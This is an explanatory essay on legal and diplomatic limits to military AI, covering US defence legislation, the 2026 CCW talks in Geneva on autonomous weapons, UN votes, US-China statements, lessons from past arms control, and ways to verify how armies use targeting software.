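A statute applies to secret programmes as well as public ones, but Congress can keep the scope of an exception secret. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The same law publicly allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, but only a classified annex described what the exception covered. Journalists later reported that parts of the work had moved to the National Security Agency.

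Work can also move to an agency that the law doesn't mention. Most of these bills concern the Department of Defense, but the CIA, which has flown armed drones for two decades, is not part of that department. Schiff at least has the intelligence and judiciary committees oversee his rules, along with the armed services committees.

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, but the vote covered the entire $1.15 trillion defence bill, so it is little evidence of how much support the AI rules have. Kelly voted no, citing the cost and the administration's conduct over the Iran war, although the draft contained his AI provision. The Republicans accepted the AI rules into the base text, which is better evidence of support, but only from one committee of one chamber.

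If a president vetoes a limit, its supporters need 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate to override the veto. Hardly any stand-alone AI bill could get that many. A limit has a better chance as part of the NDAA, because a president has to reject the whole defence bill to block one section. Trump did veto the act in December 2020, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within days. Negotiators are cautious about what they include, though, since one disputed section can delay the rest of the bill.

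### Whether a statute would freeze the technology

The usual objection to such limits is that AI changes monthly, while statutes may last for decades. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, written long before phone apps recorded their users' locations, shows how badly rules can age. If Congress had required every military model to pass a particular benchmark in 2024, today's models would probably pass it easily, and the test would no longer separate good models from bad ones. A mistaken rule would be as hard to repeal as a sensible one, and troops might have to fight under it until it was repealed.

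Lawmakers can avoid much of this by writing the duty into law and letting the Pentagon decide how to meet it. A duty to record the evidence behind each target means the same for a vehicle detector from 2017 and a language model from 2027. Definitions can last as well. The U.S. Senate's text of Kelly's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon used almost the same definition in 2012, long before it had chatbots.

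Congress also revisits defense policy more often than almost any other subject. Smith notes that it has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so it could correct a bad rule within about a year. A year is still slow for a technology with monthly updates. For emergencies, Congress could let the defense secretary suspend a rule for 90 days, provided the secretary tells the armed services committees why. The Pentagon would keep most of the flexibility of today's waiver but would need Congress to make the exception permanent.

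The objection is stronger when it concerns a law's scope. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon has remained usable, but it does not cover newer programs that propose targets and leave a person to approve them. A 2012 statute limited to autonomous weapons would have missed those programs too, and officials could have cited it as proof that Congress had dealt with the matter. A law written now could avoid this gap by covering any software that proposes a person or place for attack, whatever the software is called and whoever gives the final approval.

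## Limits that states can agree among themselves

An American statute restricting the Pentagon would not bind Chinese or Russian forces. To limit those forces too, the United States would need an agreement with their governments, and some agreements are much more binding than others.

A treaty is law between the states that join it, and it binds their later governments until they formally withdraw. A political declaration is a written promise without legal force, so a new government can drop it. A summit statement is an account of what leaders or ministers agreed at one meeting, though sometimes each side publishes its own account and the two don't match.

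Suppose two governments promise each other that a person will examine every target, and one later breaks the promise. If they had signed a treaty that provided for inspectors, an inspector might find out. Otherwise, the other government would have to learn of the breach from spies, leaks or the aftermath of a strike. It could then accuse the first of breaking the law if the promise was in a treaty, but a declaration would not be legally binding. If the two leaders had only talked, they might disagree about what they had promised.

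### Five days in Geneva

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Each of its five protocols sets rules for one category of weapon, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The 128 member states decide by consensus, which means a single objection can block a proposal.

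In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. They did not specify what it would ban or restrict, but wanted to build on a "set of elements" that a group of government experts had agreed in September.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against. The 130 exceeds the CCW's membership, so it must include some non-members. At the review conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states, which Jurist describes as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding text. Only about 70 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' work, according to *Over 70 states now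 support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). None of these majorities was enough under the consensus rule.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Russia had already argued in September that campaigners had no automatic right to speak and should not accuse member states of anything. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, notes that states had also used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate at earlier CCW meetings.

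Delegates then spent most of the week on the wording of a mandate for further work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the draft through the closed meetings. Løvold's sympathies are plainly with the treaty's supporters, but the sequence of texts is informative:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028.
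2. By Thursday evening, square brackets marked all the main parts as disputed. Somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
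5. At about two in the morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the prohibitions and restrictions.
6. By half past three, both had gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold blames Washington as well as Moscow, although the specific objections in this account of the last night all came from Russia. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States did oppose a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

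Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". It is a step on paper, because the experts must now write the instrument itself rather than formulate elements of one "without prejudging its nature", as before. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems better founded than Switzerland's optimism, because a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can reject the finished text in 2028, and armed forces can field many more autonomous weapons in the meantime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, had already told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

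### The case against a treaty

The governments that resisted a treaty gave their reasons at two meetings in September. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said through an interpreter that states needed only to obey the CCW and the law of armed conflict as they stood, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests", and accused some governments and campaigners of demanding bans based on concerns that were "very often invented ones".

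The American delegate was more conciliatory, saying that the experts had made important progress on "how existing international humanitarian law applies" to autonomous weapons. The delegate called the CCW "the best and most credible forum" because it has the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries". The United States went to the November conference wanting five more years of work on a non-binding agreement, according to *Reuters* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of a Reuters report.

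Türkiye gave the most detailed reservations, in a statement just before the experts adopted their report. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that the experts' work must not lead to a binding treaty or become the foundation of one. The delegate also said that references to human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. The concern about sharing code and data is understandable for a country that exports drones.

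Opponents of a broad ban on autonomous weapons have a serious argument. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, whether a soldier or a program chooses the target. A treaty's definitions can become outdated, and it restrains the states that obey it more than those that cheat. Some autonomous weapons may hit military targets more accurately than frightened soldiers do, so a broad ban could cost civilian lives.

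But existing law is vague about autonomy. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, and states disagree about what this requires when software will pick the target two hours after launch. A protocol could settle this by limiting how long and over what area a weapon may operate, much as an earlier protocol did for mines. Since 1996, CCW rules have required most anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The United States and Russia both accepted those rules even though general law already forbade indiscriminate attacks.

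China's position is less clear. In September its delegate favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" but also asked for a plan of work that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped once they have started and kill indiscriminately. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

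### What a protocol would leave out

Before the experts adopted their report, their chair, In den Bosch, explained which systems they had in mind. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," the chair said, not its designers' purpose. The description covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category set by staff, but not one that attacks only a particular formation of vehicles that staff have picked out. The Pentagon makes much the same distinction in Directive 3000.09.

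Maven falls outside because it proposes targets and a person approves them. Most other military uses of frontier models also fall outside. Even if Russia had accepted the seven states' plan in full, the resulting protocol would probably not have covered a model that summarises an outdated file for an officer, though it might have covered a drone swarm that used a model to interpret "vehicles used by fighters".

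Governments have written several texts that do cover decision-support software, but none of them is legally binding.

### Votes, declarations and conferences

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. Its First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote, handles disarmament. It has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023, with these results in the first three years:

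| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The totals changed little, but the United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, joining Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. A vote in favour never meant support for a treaty. In 2023 the main request was for a report from the secretary-general, which helps to explain why the United States could support the resolution while opposing binding rules.

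In 2024 the committee also voted 165 to 2 for a resolution on military AI in general, including decision-support software. It again mainly requested governments' views and a report from the secretary-general.

The promises most relevant to frontier models are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It expressly covers decision-support systems. The endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems rigorously throughout their lives, train staff against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

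These are good promises, but a breach would be hard to prove. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its independent test office by well over half. Another government could complain that this broke the promise of rigorous testing, and the Pentagon could reply that the armed services still test what they buy. The declaration sets no minimum number of testers, requires no reports from states, and creates no body to settle disputes.

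A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul, though the United States did. Neither endorsed the outcome in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and the number of countries endorsing fell to thirty-five. Those countries can still use their text to compare testing and training methods, but it doesn't restrain the United States or China, which develop nearly all the leading models.

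### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a summit statement, not a treaty, and neither side could check the other's compliance. The Senate committee's proposed nuclear ban would write the American commitment into law.

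Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

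Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The difference in wording could matter because an officer who takes twenty seconds to approve a target is "involved" in the decision but may not have much control over it. A commander who launches a swarm and lets it choose targets could also claim some involvement. Without a common text, each government can keep the reading that suits its own forces. The spoken agreement might still help officials on both sides who want to write a common text.

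### When arms control has held

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared many past attempts to limit weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They argue that a limit succeeds only if states want it and can carry it out. Whether states want it depends on how much military value they see in the weapon and how horrible they think it is. Carrying it out is easier when the limit is clear, governments can control their own forces, others can verify compliance, and few states have to agree. The cases below fit this account fairly well.

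| Weapon | Rule | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 ban, inside the CCW | Low | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 ban, outside the CCW | Higher for states that fear invasion | Mostly held until withdrawals began in 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | 1925 ban on use, 1993 ban on possession | Low against troops with protective gear | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
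| Submarines attacking merchant ships | 1936 duty to put crews in safety first | High | Collapsed in the Second World War |

The laser ban is the best evidence that the CCW can work. States adopted it by consensus before any army routinely used blinding lasers. The line was clear, because the protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Soldiers dreaded blindness, and generals had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy.

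Mines are more useful, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian invasion. They gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires, so it had bound them until they left, even though most of the great powers had not joined it. But the same fear could also keep them from renouncing autonomous drones.

The history of chemical weapons shows how much inspectors can add to an arms agreement. The main European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, largely because each expected retaliation. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned possession and sent inspectors to factories and stores. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but investigators could collect samples and identify the force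 responsible, which made Syria's denials much less credible.

The submarine rule was clear, and the major naval powers, including Germany, had accepted it. It failed because a submarine that surfaced to rescue a merchant crew lost its main protection and had no room for the crew. A German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

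When jamming has cut the link to a drone, a rule that a person must approve each target resembles the submarine rule. Obeying it would mean giving up the attack, and a losing army would be tempted to change the software. The rule is much easier to follow for planned strikes, where an officer has hours to examine the file. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks more like the laser ban, since it is clear and states would give up little by obeying it.

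Matthijs Maas is somewhat more hopeful that states can limit powerful weapons in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), which draws lessons from nuclear history. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas attributes such restraint partly to norms that states built into institutions and partly to communities of experts who persuaded governments that limits were in their interest. This suggests that a weapon can be useful without its spread being inevitable. But nuclear weapons require rare material and large plants, while anyone who has a targeting program can copy it.

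Maas's third lesson is that complex systems whose parts react quickly to each other will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that an operator may not understand the failure in time. A treaty that only required a human operator would therefore leave some of the danger in place.

### Checking software without reading it

A drone's software is harder to inspect than a forbidden chemical, which an inspector can sample. Examining the software reveals little about how the drone will behave later, because engineers can change the code in minutes and leave no visible mark on the drone. Few armed forces would let inspectors read the software, as Türkiye's reservation suggests, because doing so would also help an enemy work out how to fool the weapon.

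Inspectors could instead check records of how the software is used. An army could log each target with the data behind it, the program's version, the files the officer opened and the time spent on them. Every evening it would calculate a digital fingerprint of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It would give the fingerprint to a neutral body but keep the log. If inspectors later asked for that day's records, they could recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the original to see whether anyone had changed them. A slightly more elaborate version would let them check one entry without seeing the rest.

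Inspectors wouldn't need to open many records. If officers had approved 2 per cent of 13,000 targets without opening the file, inspectors who examined 100 records at random, fewer than one in a hundred, would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.87). Inspections would still miss attacks that nobody logged and entries that were false from the start. No army would hand even 100 target files to its enemy during a war, so inspections would work best between allies or after the fighting.

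Test records reveal less about operations. A government could give inspectors the conditions and results of a weapon's tests, along with a digital fingerprint of the software version tested, and later let them check a few fielded weapons for the same fingerprint. This would expose a government that tested a safer program and then installed a more dangerous one. But if the software were updated monthly, inspectors would have to return often, and the government would have to let them connect equipment to its weapons.

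Scharre and Lamberth suggest inspections too, along with limits on physical features, observable behaviour and computing infrastructure. Hardware is easiest to detect at the largest scale. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power, and only a few companies can make the chips. Governments could therefore count chips and monitor large training runs, but this would show them only how capable a model might be, not how an army uses it. A trained model needs far less hardware to run, and the same data centre can serve both a hospital and a military headquarters. Drone guidance runs on chips too small for satellites to detect.

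States may find it easiest to share information about incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and some collisions. The agreement limited no weapons and had no inspectors, but officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. A similar agreement for AI could require each side to call the other within an hour if one of its uncrewed vessels left its assigned area or one of its systems gave a false warning of attack. Technical staff could also meet every year. Each side would have a selfish reason to call, because the other might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. The channel announced in September could become such a system if the two governments wrote down what counts as an incident and how quickly they must report it. That would affect how they deploy AI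 but would not stop any use of it.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now look beyond the CCW. Canada and other governments did so when they left its slow talks on mines and completed their own treaty in 1997, and Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions in 2008. States can also go through the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in March 2013, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had advised governments in August to use the Assembly's autumn session to declare that they intended to start negotiations urgently.

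A treaty of this kind can affect states that never join. The United States stayed out of the cluster-munitions treaty, but it agreed to remove its stocks from bases in Britain after Britain joined. Orders for cluster bombs fell and the weapons became controversial, and in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly affect the Pentagon's allies, its suppliers and their investors. An AI company could refuse a forbidden use by citing the law in its European markets, which is a stronger position than citing its own red line.

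The American delegate's point about the "key countries" is still the best objection. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and Türkiye and India might too. Those states make or use many of the weapons in question. The states most exposed to attack might refuse to join or might leave later, as five states left the treaty banning mines. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, despite the treaty banning them and the stigma attached to them, because Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells.

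A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would therefore do little in the near term to limit the Pentagon's or the Chinese military's use of frontier models. It would restrain its members and give other governments a clear standard for criticising states that don't join. The CCW's experts can also keep drafting until 2028 while a smaller group of states negotiates elsewhere, as happened with mines.

Governments that drafted their own treaty could also choose its scope. If they included software that only proposes targets, the treaty would cover far more of what armies do with frontier models today. But they would lose supporters, because many governments that are willing to ban robotic weapons they don't own would hesitate to accept rules for targeting software their staff already use.
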